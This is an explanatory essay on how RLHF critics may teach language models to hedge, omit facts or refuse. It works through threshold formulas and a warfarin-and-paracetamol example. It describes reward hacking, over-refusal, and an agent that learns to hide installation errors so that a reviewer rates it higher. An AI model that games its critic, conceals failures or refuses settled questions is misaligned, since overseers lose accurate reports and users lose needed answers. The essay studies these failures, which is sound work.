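# Whether critics trained on human judgements teach AI models to hedge and leave things out, and how to measure it

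## Critics, policies and the ways an answer can avoid being marked wrong

In the training of AI language models, a critic is a model that scores or comments on another model's answers. Developers need critics because a language model in training writes far more answers than people could read. People judge a sample, a critic learns to predict their judgements, and the critic then scores the rest. The critic can also learn the reviewers' habits and pass them on to the model being trained. For example, reviewers may mark down a false sentence but overlook a missing fact, because only the false sentence is visible on the page. If they do, training could teach the model to say less and commit to less.

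### How a judgement becomes a training signal

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human preferences between answers and fit a second model to them. Finally, they adjust the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Researchers call the model being adjusted the policy. The second model is called a reward model if it returns a single number, and this is the most common kind of critic.

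OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe. A team of about 40 contractors ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. A ranking breaks down into pairs, each with a chosen answer and a rejected one. The reward model gives the two answers scores, *r*(chosen) and *r*(rejected), and a standard formula turns the gap between them into the probability that a person would pick the first:

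P = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)))

Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Suppose reviewers see many pairs of equally good answers, one with an extra warning and one without, and pick the one with the warning 60 times in 100. The reward model fits these choices best when it scores the answer with the warning ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, higher. Nobody decided that a warning should be worth 0.4 points, and the data don't record why the reviewers chose as they did.

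In the last step, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers usually limit this by subtracting a penalty when the policy drifts far from its starting point. Random disagreement among reviewers does fairly little harm. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, but much of that disagreement averages out over thousands of pairs. A bias that most reviewers share, even one of 0.4 of a point, pushes the policy the same way in every batch.

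### Which critics inherit human habits

A reward model fitted to people's choices inherits their habits directly, because those choices are what it has to predict.

Critics that write text are a less direct case. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to read code and write comments on its faults. Contractors rated sample critiques on a scale of 1 to 7, a reward model learned to predict the ratings, and reinforcement learning moved CriticGPT towards critiques with higher predicted ratings. Such a critic is therefore shaped by what people like in a critique, which may differ from what the same people like in an answer. CriticGPT also attaches each comment to a passage it quotes from the answer, which makes omissions harder to flag because a missing line can't be quoted. It can still flag some, as in one published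 sample where it quotes a line of encryption code and comments that error handling is absent.

CriticGPT is also a policy, and it showed something like the suspected fault. McAleese and colleagues found that the version trained by reinforcement learning alone made fewer false complaints than ordinary ChatGPT but could be less thorough. They attribute the lower thoroughness to its conservatism and to the smaller amount of computing they used to train it. I would not rely on this case, though, because CriticGPT made fewer false complaints and was more thorough than a ChatGPT trained with a similar amount of computing.

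A prompted judge is a general language model that is instructed to grade answers but has not been trained on human ratings for that job. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference at a dollar or more and one from a leading AI model at under a cent. Human habits affect the judge only indirectly, through whatever feedback shaped the general model, and its instructions can override them. A prompted judge that overlooks missing facts is therefore poor evidence that human reviewers taught it to. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI feedback is the reverse, though a tendency that reviewers share would also bias the human data. Developers can also give a judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for one prompt. A rubric can name a fact that the answer must contain, so that an answer loses points for omitting it.

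### One question, six replies

A person on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, might ask whether paracetamol is safe to take for a bad back. According to the British NHS's *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*, paracetamol is safe with warfarin at the lowest dose that controls the pain, but taking more than four 500 mg tablets a day for longer than a few days may slow clotting further and lead to bleeding. The guidance also advises against taking ibuprofen or aspirin unless a doctor agrees.

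| Reply | Example | Cost to the person asking | What a hurried reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and committal | "Yes. Take the lowest dose that works, and no more than four 500 mg tablets a day if you need it for longer than a few days. More can cause bleeding." | None | A clear answer, with a number that takes effort to check |
| Correct but hedged | "I'm not sure, but I think that's probably fine. More than four 500 mg tablets a day for over a few days might cause bleeding." | Doubt about settled advice, and perhaps needless pain | Modesty, or ignorance |
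| Correct but buried in caveats | The first reply, in the middle of a paragraph on how bodies differ and why this is not medical advice | Time, and a fair chance of missing the dose limit | Thoroughness, and nothing false |
| Correct but missing an important fact | "Yes, paracetamol is safe with warfarin." | A risk of bleeding after a week of full doses | A short, true, confident answer |
| Refusal | "I can't advise on combining medicines. Please ask a pharmacist." | Delay, or a guess without help | An obvious non-answer, or prudence |
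| Confidently wrong | "Yes, and ibuprofen is just as safe if paracetamol isn't enough." | A higher risk of bleeding | A clear, helpful answer, unless the reviewer knows about ibuprofen |

The fourth reply is the troubling one because everything in it is true. A leaflet from University Hospital Southampton likewise allows occasional paracetamol but warns about prolonged or regular use. The medical paper *Acetaminophen and warfarin* (acetaminophen is the American name for paracetamol) cites a study that linked higher doses of the drug to a greater risk of an INR above 6. The INR measures how slowly blood clots, and most people on warfarin aim for 2 to 3. The paper adds that reports of problems are rare, but it also gives a common regimen after skin surgery as 1 g every six hours, which is twice the daily amount at which the NHS warning starts. Someone who heard only "yes" could reach that dose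 without feeling reckless.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to rate answers from 1 to 5 and another group to mark ten kinds of error in them. Refusals lowered the overall rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Crowdworkers agreed closely on what was a refusal (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well on what was a factual error (0.64), which a reviewer has to recognise or take the time to look up. They gave their worst ratings to answers in an unassertive tone and overlooked more factual errors when the tone was assertive, so real reviewers might rate the confidently wrong reply rather well. None of the ten kinds of error was a missing fact, so the study doesn't show how much the fourth reply's rating would have dropped.

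### Three links

The hypothesis is a chain of three claims, and each can fail while the others hold:

1. Reviewers take more off an answer for a visible error than for an equally serious omission, or for needless hedges and caveats.
2. The critic learns this imbalance from their ratings.
3. The policy exploits it, and raises its score by leaving things out, qualifying them or declining to answer.

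A researcher can test the first link by showing reviewers matched pairs, two versions of the same answer that differ in only one respect. The first and fourth replies above come close to such a pair. Giving the same pairs to the critic tests the second link. Testing the third requires a training run and a count of the model's claims, hedges, caveats and refusals before and after it.

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that human judgements had taught InstructGPT to hedge. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict it, and listed the unpredictable factors before the likely outcomes. The researchers had told their contractors to reward humility about what one knows. They suspected that the contractors therefore favoured hedged answers and that the reward model learned this preference. The explanation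 is plausible, but it rests on a handful of examples, which they did not follow up with counts. It also traces the hedging to an instruction rather than to any natural dislike of visible errors.

Newer work supports individual links. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers trained a reward model on pairs of answers in which the preferred one was longer and more hedged. On other pairs, its preferences then had a correlation of 0.26 with the difference in hedging, compared with 0.07 for the original model. So a reward model can learn to prefer hedged answers from its data, though the effect is modest. For the third link, *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares an image-describing model before and after training on an AI judge's preferences. After training, hedging phrases were between 1.2 times ("possibly")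 and 4.1 times ("seems to be") as common. The experiment used no human ratings of those answers, so it shows a policy learning to hedge from a judge's preferences but doesn't test the first link.

### Why each behaviour needs its own measurement

Hedging, caveats, omission and refusal need separate scores, because a critic can reward one and punish another. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models and found that all of them preferred a blunt wrong answer to the same wrong answer with an expression of doubt. The models also marked down correct answers that opened with doubt. A policy trained against them would be rewarded for hedging less, but the same models might still give full marks to an incomplete answer. In a single score for evasiveness, the two effects could cancel and make the critic look sound.

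*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) points out that RLHF can treat a refusal as unhelpful. The usual training on problems with checkable answers gives "I don't know" no advantage over a wrong answer, so a policy trained this way loses nothing by guessing. Lambert lists both hedging and over-refusal among the signs that training has optimised a policy too heavily for its critic's scores. But he argues that the notorious refusals of 2023, when chat models declined to explain how to "kill" a computer process, owed much to developers' data guidelines and to the instructions and filters around the model.

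These behaviours also occur together, which makes them easy to confuse. When Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer in a cautious and uncertain way, refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. The answers also tended to be shorter and contain fewer factual claims that could be wrong. A low rating for such an answer might be due to its tone, its refusal to engage or its missing content, and only a matched pair of answers can separate these causes.

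### When a hedge or an omission is no fault

A hedge that matches real uncertainty is good. OpenAI's (2025) document on how its models should behave lists expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the harm from errors. Suppose the person on warfarin asks about an obscure herbal remedy. The NHS says there is not enough information to call most of these safe, so "nobody knows whether that's safe" is accurate, and a confident yes or no would be wrong. The same reply about paracetamol would be evasive, because the answer is settled. A policy may also be unsure of something that experts know, and then it should say that it is unsure. A hedge is evasive when it appears whether or not the policy has grounds for doubt. A tester can check for this by comparing how often hedged and unhedged answers turn out to be right.

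Counting hedges is a cruder test. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, allows each caption a quota of uncertain phrases that grows with its length, then cuts the reward by about 10% for each phrase beyond it. This is meant to discourage systematic hedging that games the judge, without penalising occasional natural doubt. However, a quota doesn't distinguish honest hedges from evasive ones, and a caption of a blurred photograph may need more hedges than the quota allows.

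Caveats need similar care. The most useful sentence in the first reply, the limit of four tablets, is a caveat. The advice to see a pharmacist also has a basis, since the NHS tells people on warfarin to check before they take any new medicine. A critic that punished every caveat would teach the model to drop the dose limit along with the padding, which is the kind of omission the critic should prevent.

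Not every omission matters. *Acetaminophen and warfarin* discusses the liver enzymes through which the two drugs may interact, but a reply to someone with a bad back can leave them out without losing anything the person needs. The dose limit does matter, because it changes how many tablets the person should take.

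## When a critic's penalties favour omission or hedging

A policy answering the warfarin question may have a figure for the dose limit but not full confidence in it. It can state the figure outright, hedge it or leave it out, and training favours whichever option scores best on average. The confidence needed for stating it outright to score best depends on how large the critic's penalties are and how reliably the critic applies them.

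### Stating a claim or leaving it out

Take one claim that the answer should contain, and let p be the probability that the policy's version of it is true. Five numbers describe the critic:

- c, the penalty for a false claim
- d_c, the chance that the critic catches a false claim
- m, the penalty for a missing claim
- d_o, the chance that the critic notices a missing claim
- g, the bonus for a correct claim

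Stating the claim earns the bonus if it is true and risks the penalty if it is false, so on average it scores p·g − (1 − p)·d_c·c. Leaving it out scores −d_o·m. That holds even if the policy's version was false, because the answer lacks the point either way. Stating the claim therefore scores higher when

p > (d_c·c − d_o·m) / (g + d_c·c)

Suppose a false claim costs 1 point, a missing one costs half a point and a correct one earns nothing. With a critic that catches every fault, the threshold is 0.50, so it pays to state anything more likely true than false. If the critic catches 90% of false claims but only 10% of omissions, the threshold rises to 0.94. A dose limit that the policy gets right nine times in ten would then score better left out. A bonus of half a point for a correct claim brings the threshold down to 0.61, even though the critic still misses nine omissions in ten. (If the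 critic also pays the bonus for false claims it fails to catch, the figure is 0.59.)

With no bonus, the threshold is 1 minus 1/R, where R is (d_c·c)/(d_o·m). R is the critic's penalty ratio, which is the average score lost for getting the claim wrong divided by the average lost for leaving it out. It is 2 for the perfect critic above and 18 for the lopsided one. A tester can estimate R from average score drops, without knowing whether the critic missed the omissions or detected them but penalised them lightly. The error and the omission should be equally serious, because otherwise a high ratio may only reflect the greater harm done by the error.

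The incentive comes from a critic catching wrong additions more often than omissions, not from poor detection alone. A critic that caught only 10% of each would also have a threshold of 0.50 if it gave no bonus. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to expect this imbalance: a wrongly added item is on the page for a reviewer to challenge, but to find a missing item the reviewer must work out what should have been there. In the paper's tests, language models caught planted additions six to seven times as often as planted omissions, which would give a threshold of 0.92 or 0.93 with the penalties above. Those were general models checking sets of acceptable answers, so the figure may not apply to critics trained on human ratings.

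The threshold also doesn't measure how strongly training favours omission. With the lopsided critic and no bonus, dropping a claim that is 90% likely to be true gains only 0.04 points, which a slight preference for fuller answers could outweigh. Dropping one that is 60% likely to be true gains 0.31. So I expect doubtful claims to disappear long before nearly certain ones do.

A critic can also penalise omissions more, on average, than errors. The threshold then falls below zero, and a model scores higher by stating even a claim that is almost certainly false. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a milder version of this. Many rubric items in that study rewarded the presence of particular content, and answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over training. Longer answers satisfied more of those items but also contained more claims, each with some chance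 of being wrong. This evidence is correlational, but it is in the direction the formula predicts.

Some rewards have no penalty for omission. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, analyse a rule under which a true claim gains g points, a false one loses c points and a missing one scores zero. The best policy is then to state a claim only if its probability of being true exceeds c/(g + c). Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained a model with a reward of this kind. An automated checker compares each claim with retrieved evidence, and a supported claim adds 0.4 points while any other subtracts 0.6. Adding a claim therefore raises the expected reward only if the claim is more than 60% likely to pass. Liu and Wang chose this design to stop the model from adding many poor claims. But every claim counts the same once the answer passes their checks for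 relevance and format, so the reward favours leaving out a dose limit that is 55% likely to pass, just as it would a trivial claim with the same chance.

### Hedging instead

A hedge keeps the claim in the answer and may soften the penalty if it is wrong. Suppose it cuts that penalty to a fraction k, and costs h points when the claim is right because the critic gives the confident version a higher score. Hedging then beats flat assertion when

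(1 − p)·(1 − k)·d_c·c > p·h

The left side is the average penalty that the hedge avoids, and the right side is the average number of points it loses. This example keeps d_c·c at 0.9, as for the lopsided critic, and assumes the hedge removes 70% of the penalty (k = 0.3). If hedging a true claim loses 0.1 points, hedging scores higher whenever p is below 0.86. If it loses 0.5 points, hedging scores higher only when p is below 0.56.

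Neither m nor d_o appears in this condition. Omission depends on how the critic treats missing claims and hedging on how it treats tone, so a critic can handle one correctly but not the other. Fixing a critic so that it no longer favours one can push the policy into the other. The table gives the best-scoring choice for several critics, all of which catch 90% of false claims, with c = 1, m = 0.5 and k = 0.3. It assumes that a hedged claim counts as present.

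| Critic | Leave the claim out | Hedge it | State it flatly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices 10% of omissions; no bonus; h = 0.1 | p below 0.94 | Never | p above 0.94 |
| Notices 10% of omissions; bonus 0.5; h = 0.1 | p below 0.33 | p from 0.33 to 0.86 | p above 0.86 |
| Notices 10% of omissions; bonus 0.5; h = 0.5 | p below 0.61 | Never | p above 0.61 |
| Notices 90% of omissions; no bonus; h = 0.1 | Never | p below 0.86 | p above 0.86 |

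The critic in the top row hardly penalises hedging, but the expected penalty for omission is even lower, so a policy trained against it does best by leaving claims out instead of hedging them. A tester who counted only hedges would miss the problem. The critic in the bottom row detects most omissions, and the policy's best response is to hedge every doubtful claim, including those that are probably false given the evidence it has. Better detection of omissions therefore needs to be combined with some penalty for needless hedging.

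The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave hedged answers lower scores, whether the answers were right or wrong. In the notation here, k is above 1 and h is above zero, so a hedged claim always scores lower than the same claim stated flatly. The result doesn't show whether the models favour omission, because neither k nor h affects whether a claim scores better stated flatly or left out.

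Unlike a hedge, a caveat doesn't change how confidently the answer states the claim beside it, so the critic has no obvious reason to reduce the penalty if that claim is false. Adding one mainly raises the score when the critic gives points for the caveat itself, as with the extra warning worth 0.4 points in the earlier example of 60-to-40 preferences.

### When one false claim costs the whole reward

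The pressure to say less is strongest when a single error loses the whole reward. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), a language model compares the whole answer with retrieved web documents and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.

If a critic passes an answer only when every claim is true, and claims are independent and each 95% likely to be true, an answer with 20 claims passes 36% of the time and one with 5 passes 77%. No level of confidence makes adding a claim worthwhile, because even one that is 99% likely to be true lowers the chance of passing. To make the longer answer worth writing, the critic would have to reward it about 2.2 times as much as the shorter one when it passes.

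Assuming that errors are independent often overstates the pressure to omit claims. A biography that confuses two people with the same name may get most of its facts wrong because of that one mistake. If each claim had a 95% chance of being correct, and all 20 were either all correct or all wrong, the answer would pass 95% of the time regardless of its length.

The other restraint is the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, which Chen, Asai and colleagues include in their training objective. In theory, the best policy under such a penalty multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where β sets the strength of the penalty. At 0.001, the value they used for the larger of their two models, the best policy would almost never give failing answers and would keep passing answers at the same frequencies relative to one another.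 If the starting policy wrote 20-claim and 5-claim answers equally often, the share of 20-claim answers would fall from 50% to 32%. An empty answer would always pass, but it would stay rare if the starting policy almost never gave one. After their training run, the model still made 13.6 claims per biography, down from 30.0, with almost no loss of correct ones.

When a question has a single answer, leaving out the claim means declining to answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* proposes a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering pays when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is the earlier formula with perfect detection and no omission penalty. The threshold is 0.50 when λ is 1, and 0.99 when λ is 100, the value that the paper suggests for medical diagnosis. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) starts from the threshold instead: to make a model answer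 only when its confidence exceeds t, tell it that a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. That is 1 point for t = 0.5 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (The paper also lists 2 points for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

These thresholds assume a reliable critic. A critic that misses errors lowers them, which encourages guessing. Suppose it catches half of all wrong answers and gives the rest full marks. With λ = 1, the threshold falls from 0.50 to zero, so a guess scores at least as well on average as "I don't know", however unlikely it is to be right. With λ = 9, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.80. A critic that misses omissions encourages the model to leave things out.

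They also assume that the policy can tell its good answers from its bad ones. *Honesty over Accuracy* notes that the threshold is the best rule for an agent whose confidence matches its accuracy, and that trained models only approximate this. A policy that is right 85% of the time but cannot tell which answers are right does best to refuse every question once the threshold passes 0.85. This may be part of why the paper's model trained with λ = 20, a threshold of 0.95, ended up refusing everything.

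### What the reviewer cannot see

So far, we have taken the chance of noticing an omission as given. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model why a reviewer might fail to notice one. A policy's actions produce a full sequence of events, but the reviewer sees only part of it, such as a log. The reviewer forms a belief about what probably happened and values the log at the average over those possibilities. When the reviewer compares two logs, the probability of choosing each one depends on the gap between their values, as in the formula for training a reward model.

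Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the reviewer had seen everything. Given enough comparisons, the reward model learns how good each sequence of events looks to the reviewer. Training then maximises the policy's average apparent value (J_obs in Lang and colleagues' notation), although the developer wanted to maximise its average true value (J).

Their main example is an agent that installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The agent can also run the CUDA installation with error messages switched off. Let q be the reviewer's suspicion, on seeing a log that mentions only the drivers, that the agent hid a failure. With a penalty of 1 point for hiding, the values are:

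| What happened | True value | What the log shows | Value to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stopped after the drivers | 1 | Drivers installed | 1 − 6q |
| CUDA installed | 11 | Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error visible | −4 | Drivers installed, then an error | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | Drivers installed | 1 − 6q |

A hidden failure looks better to the reviewer than a visible one when 1 − 6q is greater than −4, where q is the reviewer's probability that a quiet log conceals a failure. This holds whenever q is below 0.83. Suppose the installation works half the time and q is 0.5. Trying it openly is worth 3.5 points on average, and the reviewer scores it at 3.5. Trying it with errors hidden is worth only 3.0, but the reviewer scores it at 4.5, so RLHF selects hiding. Lang and colleagues tested this without human participants, by fitting reward models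 to the choices of a simulated reviewer, and the agent's behaviour switched at the value of q that the theory predicted.

They call this failure deceptive inflation. The reviewer overestimates the trained policy more than the truly best policy, and the trained policy has a higher apparent value. In the opposite failure, which they call overjustification, the reviewer underestimates the trained policy less than the best one, but the trained policy has a lower true value. For example, suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing and q is 0.9. The agent should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1 point, but a reviewer this suspicious values the quiet log at −4.4. Trying CUDA openly is worth −2.5, and the reviewer values it correctly. RLHF therefore selects the CUDA installation, even though it will probably fail, because the reviewer rates the open attempt above the quiet log.

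A written answer can have the same ambiguity. "Yes, paracetamol is safe with warfarin" reads the same whether there is no dose limit or the model omitted one, and a reviewer who doesn't know about the limit has little reason to suspect an omission. Stock caveats could be a form of overjustification if they reassure the reviewer and waste the reader's time. This is an analogy, since Lang and colleagues studied installation logs, not hedged or incomplete prose.

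Their theorem applies when the same events always produce the same log. If the policy that RLHF rates best is not truly the best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best policy. This follows because a policy's apparent value minus its true value equals the reviewer's average overestimate minus the average underestimate. A policy that is worse but looks at least as good has a larger gap between the two values, so it must have a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate or both. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as an inequality in which the evaluation error must shift in the worse policy's favour by at least as much as its true value falls. In the CUDA example with even odds, hiding errors lowers true value by 0.5 points and raises evaluation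 error by 1.5 points.

The theorem states what must be true if RLHF chooses a worse policy. It doesn't guarantee that RLHF will do so, or establish which failure would occur or how large it would be. It also assumes unlimited comparisons, a policy that fully maximises the learned reward, and a reviewer who averages over possibilities in a way that real people don't. A reviewer can overrate even the truly best policy, as one of the paper's smaller examples shows, so finding that reviewers overrate an answer isn't enough to show that training went wrong.

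### Reviewers who expect omissions

Including the reviewer's suspicion changes the first calculation considerably. Suppose a reviewer doesn't specifically identify the dose limit as missing, but knows that advice on painkillers usually includes one. The reviewer therefore assumes a 50% chance that something important is missing and deducts half the omission penalty. With 10% of omissions still noticed outright, the threshold for stating the claim falls from 0.94 to 0.69. If the reviewer deducted the full penalty, it would fall to 0.44.

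Lang and colleagues prove that if the reviewer knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly about what the log leaves out, every policy's apparent value equals its true value, so a policy gains nothing on average by hiding things. They call these assumptions unrealistic. Knowing the current policy is especially difficult because reviewers often judge answers from an earlier version. A discount set for a policy that omits the dose limit 20% of the time is far too small once training has raised that rate to 80%.

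The discount also has to be larger for answers that leave out something important. A reviewer who takes the same amount off every answer changes nothing, because the reward model learns only from differences between answers. For example, a pharmacist would know that a reply about warfarin and paracetamol needs a dose limit, but a crowdworker who has never heard of the limit has no reason to prefer the reply that includes it, however suspicious they are.

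Distrusting silence can also cause problems, because silence doesn't always hide a failure. In another example from Lang and colleagues, an agent has to install NumPy, a Python library, and a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log. The agent can turn on detailed logging, which proves that the installation worked but produces output the reviewer doesn't want. Suppose the installation works half the time and the unwanted output carries a 1-point penalty. If the reviewer thinks an empty log has more than a 30% chance of meaning success, RLHF selects an agent that skips the installation and gets credit for it anyway. Below 30%, it selects one that uses detailed logging. However much the reviewer trusts an empty log, RLHF never selects the best choice, which is to install NumPy without detailed logging. By analogy, a reviewer who distrusts every short answer may teach a policy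 to pad the complete ones.

Another approach is to build the reviewer's limited view into the training method. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where standard RLHF had chosen the wrong policy. Their method found the best policy in only three, even with the reviewer's beliefs known exactly, and they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth case, the reviewer's choices did not contain enough information to determine which policy was best.

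*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests a simpler step for some cases, showing the reward model only what the reviewer saw. This removes a mismatch between what the reviewer judged and what the reward model is given, and might help the reward model generalise. In the CUDA example, though, the incentive to hide errors would remain, because the quiet log would still earn 1 − 6q. With written answers, the reviewer and the reward model usually have the same text already, but the reviewer doesn't know what the text should have contained.

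## Whether human reviewers punish errors more than omissions

Reviewers may punish errors more than omissions because they notice errors more often, or because they deduct more for the errors they notice. The penalty ratio R combines both effects. If reviewers notice errors twice as often as omissions, and deduct 1.5 times as much for a noticed error as for a noticed omission, R is 3. Anyone trying to lower R needs to know which effect is responsible, because a checklist helps reviewers notice a missing fact but may not change how much they deduct for it.

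### How often reviewers notice each fault

Like language models, people can overlook omissions because they must first work out what is missing. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that a clinician checking a software-drafted consultation note must reconstruct the consultation from memory to find what was left out.

The most direct test on people didn't find the expected gap between errors and omissions. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted both kinds of fault in AI-drafted messages to patients and had physicians review them. According to the survey of human results in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the physicians caught between 25% and 33% of the omissions and a similar share of the objective errors. Even if they caught 33% of the errors and 25% of the omissions, they would have caught errors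 only 1.3 times as often, far short of the six- to sevenfold gap that Chen and colleagues found in language models.

This is decent evidence against a large gap among physicians, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. A study needs about 460 readings of each kind of fault to distinguish a catch rate of a third from one of a quarter with 80% power, and more if each reviewer contributes many readings. Physicians also know what a reply should contain, but many of the contractors who supply training ratings don't.

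Fox and colleagues also list results from Bedi, Lin and colleagues' *CARE* (2026), from Shen and colleagues' 2026 study of radiologists, and from MEDEC, a set of clinical notes with planted errors.

| Reviewers | Fault | Result | Why the figure is hard to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians in Biro and colleagues' study | Errors and omissions | Caught about 25–33% of each | The only row with both faults in one task |
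| Clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study | Omissions | Caught 50.4% | They had the source text, and finding missing content was their task |
| Twelve radiologists in Shen and colleagues' study | Missing words | Caught 42–92%, with a mean of 61.8% | A missing word can leave a visible gap in its sentence |
| Two physicians on MEDEC | Errors | 81% and 69% accuracy | This is accuracy at flagging whole notes, not the share of errors caught |

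The tasks in the second and bottom rows differ too much to compare, so the two results don't establish that people catch most errors and only half of omissions.

The second row does show how hard omissions are to find, even under good conditions. Three clinicians completed 75 reviews of AI-written medical summaries, with the source beside them, and spent about 11 minutes on each. Without help, they highlighted only half of the omissions that a language model had identified in advance. When software flagged likely omissions, the share they highlighted themselves rose to 60.3%, though chance could explain that rise (p = 0.08). Adding the omissions that only the software had flagged brought the total to 79.0%, and reviews took no longer.

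What reviewers look for also affects whether they notice omissions. None of the people interviewed for *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) had thought seriously about omissions in clinical AI tools until the interviewer raised the subject. But when reviewers set out to count omissions in three audits of AI-written clinical notes, cited by Fox and colleagues, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all the errors they found. These counts can't show what share of omissions the auditors missed, but they do show that reviewers can notice missing content when they look for it.

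*MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) found that a second look also helps. When people who marked errors in translations went over the marked texts again, the number of marked errors rose on average, even when they were checking their own work. The result covers all errors together, so extra time may not close the gap between errors and omissions. Still, a contractor who has a minute or two to pick the better of two answers has neither the time nor the prompting that helped these reviewers.

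### How much reviewers take off once they have noticed

Psychologists call the tendency to judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful failures to act "omission bias". Ritov and Baron are usually cited for this finding. *Deontological and Altruistic Guilt Feelings* illustrates it with parents who know that a disease is riskier than its vaccine but still hesitate to vaccinate their child, because creating a small risk feels worse to them than leaving a larger one in place.

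*Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* gives an idea of how much more harshly people judge acts than omissions. Participants rated how wrong various offences were when someone committed them and when someone was guilty only by omission. Injury scored 20.0 on average as an act and 11.8 as an omission, and littering scored 12.1 and 9.8. Across ten of the offences, which also included cheating and euthanasia, acts scored between 1.2 and 1.7 times as high as omissions. The difference was statistically clear for all ten except marijuana use.

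The participants knew about every omission they judged, so these ratios measure only severity. If reviewers of text had the same ratios, noticed both faults equally often and gave no bonus for correct claims, the threshold for stating a claim would be between 0.16 and 0.42. A policy would then gain only by dropping claims it thought more likely false than true, which is hardly a fault. If reviewers also caught errors 1.3 times as often as omissions, the highest threshold would rise to 0.57. Omission bias of this size is therefore too weak to teach a policy to leave out things it mostly believes, unless reviewers also notice omissions much less often than errors.

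These moral judgements may also carry over only partly to grading. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* repeats a common explanation for them, that people see actions as more responsible for an outcome than inactions, and so more blameworthy. But a reviewer usually isn't blaming anyone and mainly wants to know whether the answer is useful. Someone who replies to a direct question has also taken on a duty to answer it, so leaving out the dose limit is closer to a pharmacist's negligence than to a passer-by's failure to help. Both differences should bring the ratio closer to 1. On the other hand, a reviewer who may have to justify a low mark can do so more easily for an error than for an omission, because they can quote a false sentence, whereas someone could reply that the missing information wasn't needed.

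Studies of how experts mark text are a better guide, and so far they show no clear extra penalty for false content. In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 300 rewritten radiology reports. Two radiologists then compared each report with the original, without knowing what had changed. Together they logged 1,582 errors, of which 57% were invented findings and 9% were omissions. They judged 71% of the invented findings clinically insignificant, often because the added finding was benign. Based on the published totals, the share was about the same for all other errors. Only about a fifth of those other errors were omissions, so the comparison doesn't show how harshly the radiologists judged omissions in particular.

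*CRIMSON* (2026) introduces a dataset in which three radiologists rated the overall quality of 200 AI-written or edited reports from 1 to 5. They also marked each report's false and missing findings, with the clinical significance of each. Regressing the ratings on the numbers of significant false and missing findings would estimate how many points the radiologists deduct for each kind. Since they marked the faults themselves, this would largely separate how harshly they punish a fault from whether they notice it. It might understate any difference, however, because the scale describes a score of 2 as "most key findings missing or false", so the radiologists were instructed to treat the two alike.

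### What crowdworkers penalised in 2023

The people who train reward models are often not experts, and Hosking and colleagues ran the fullest early study of what such people penalise. Their 900 answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers checked the answers for ten faults: harmful content, bad grammar, acting outside a chatbot's role, repetition, refusal, wrong format, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresenting the request and self-contradiction. Another group gave the answers overall ratings. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how far each fault lowered those ratings, with the other faults held constant.

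Six of the ten had a measurable effect. Misrepresenting the request, like factual error, had a much smaller effect than refusal. The other four each occurred in fewer than 1% of answers, so there were few examples from which to estimate their effects.

None of the ten was a missing fact, so these weights can't give a penalty ratio. But a refusal leaves out everything, and every rater will notice it. Crowdworkers punished refusals more than factual errors, which suggests that they do mind missing content when they can see it, and that any leniency towards a missing dose limit comes mostly from not noticing. The comparison is rough, because the weight for factual errors also depends on both whether the crowdworkers noticed an error and how serious they thought it was. Those who gave the ratings may have overlooked errors that the other group found.

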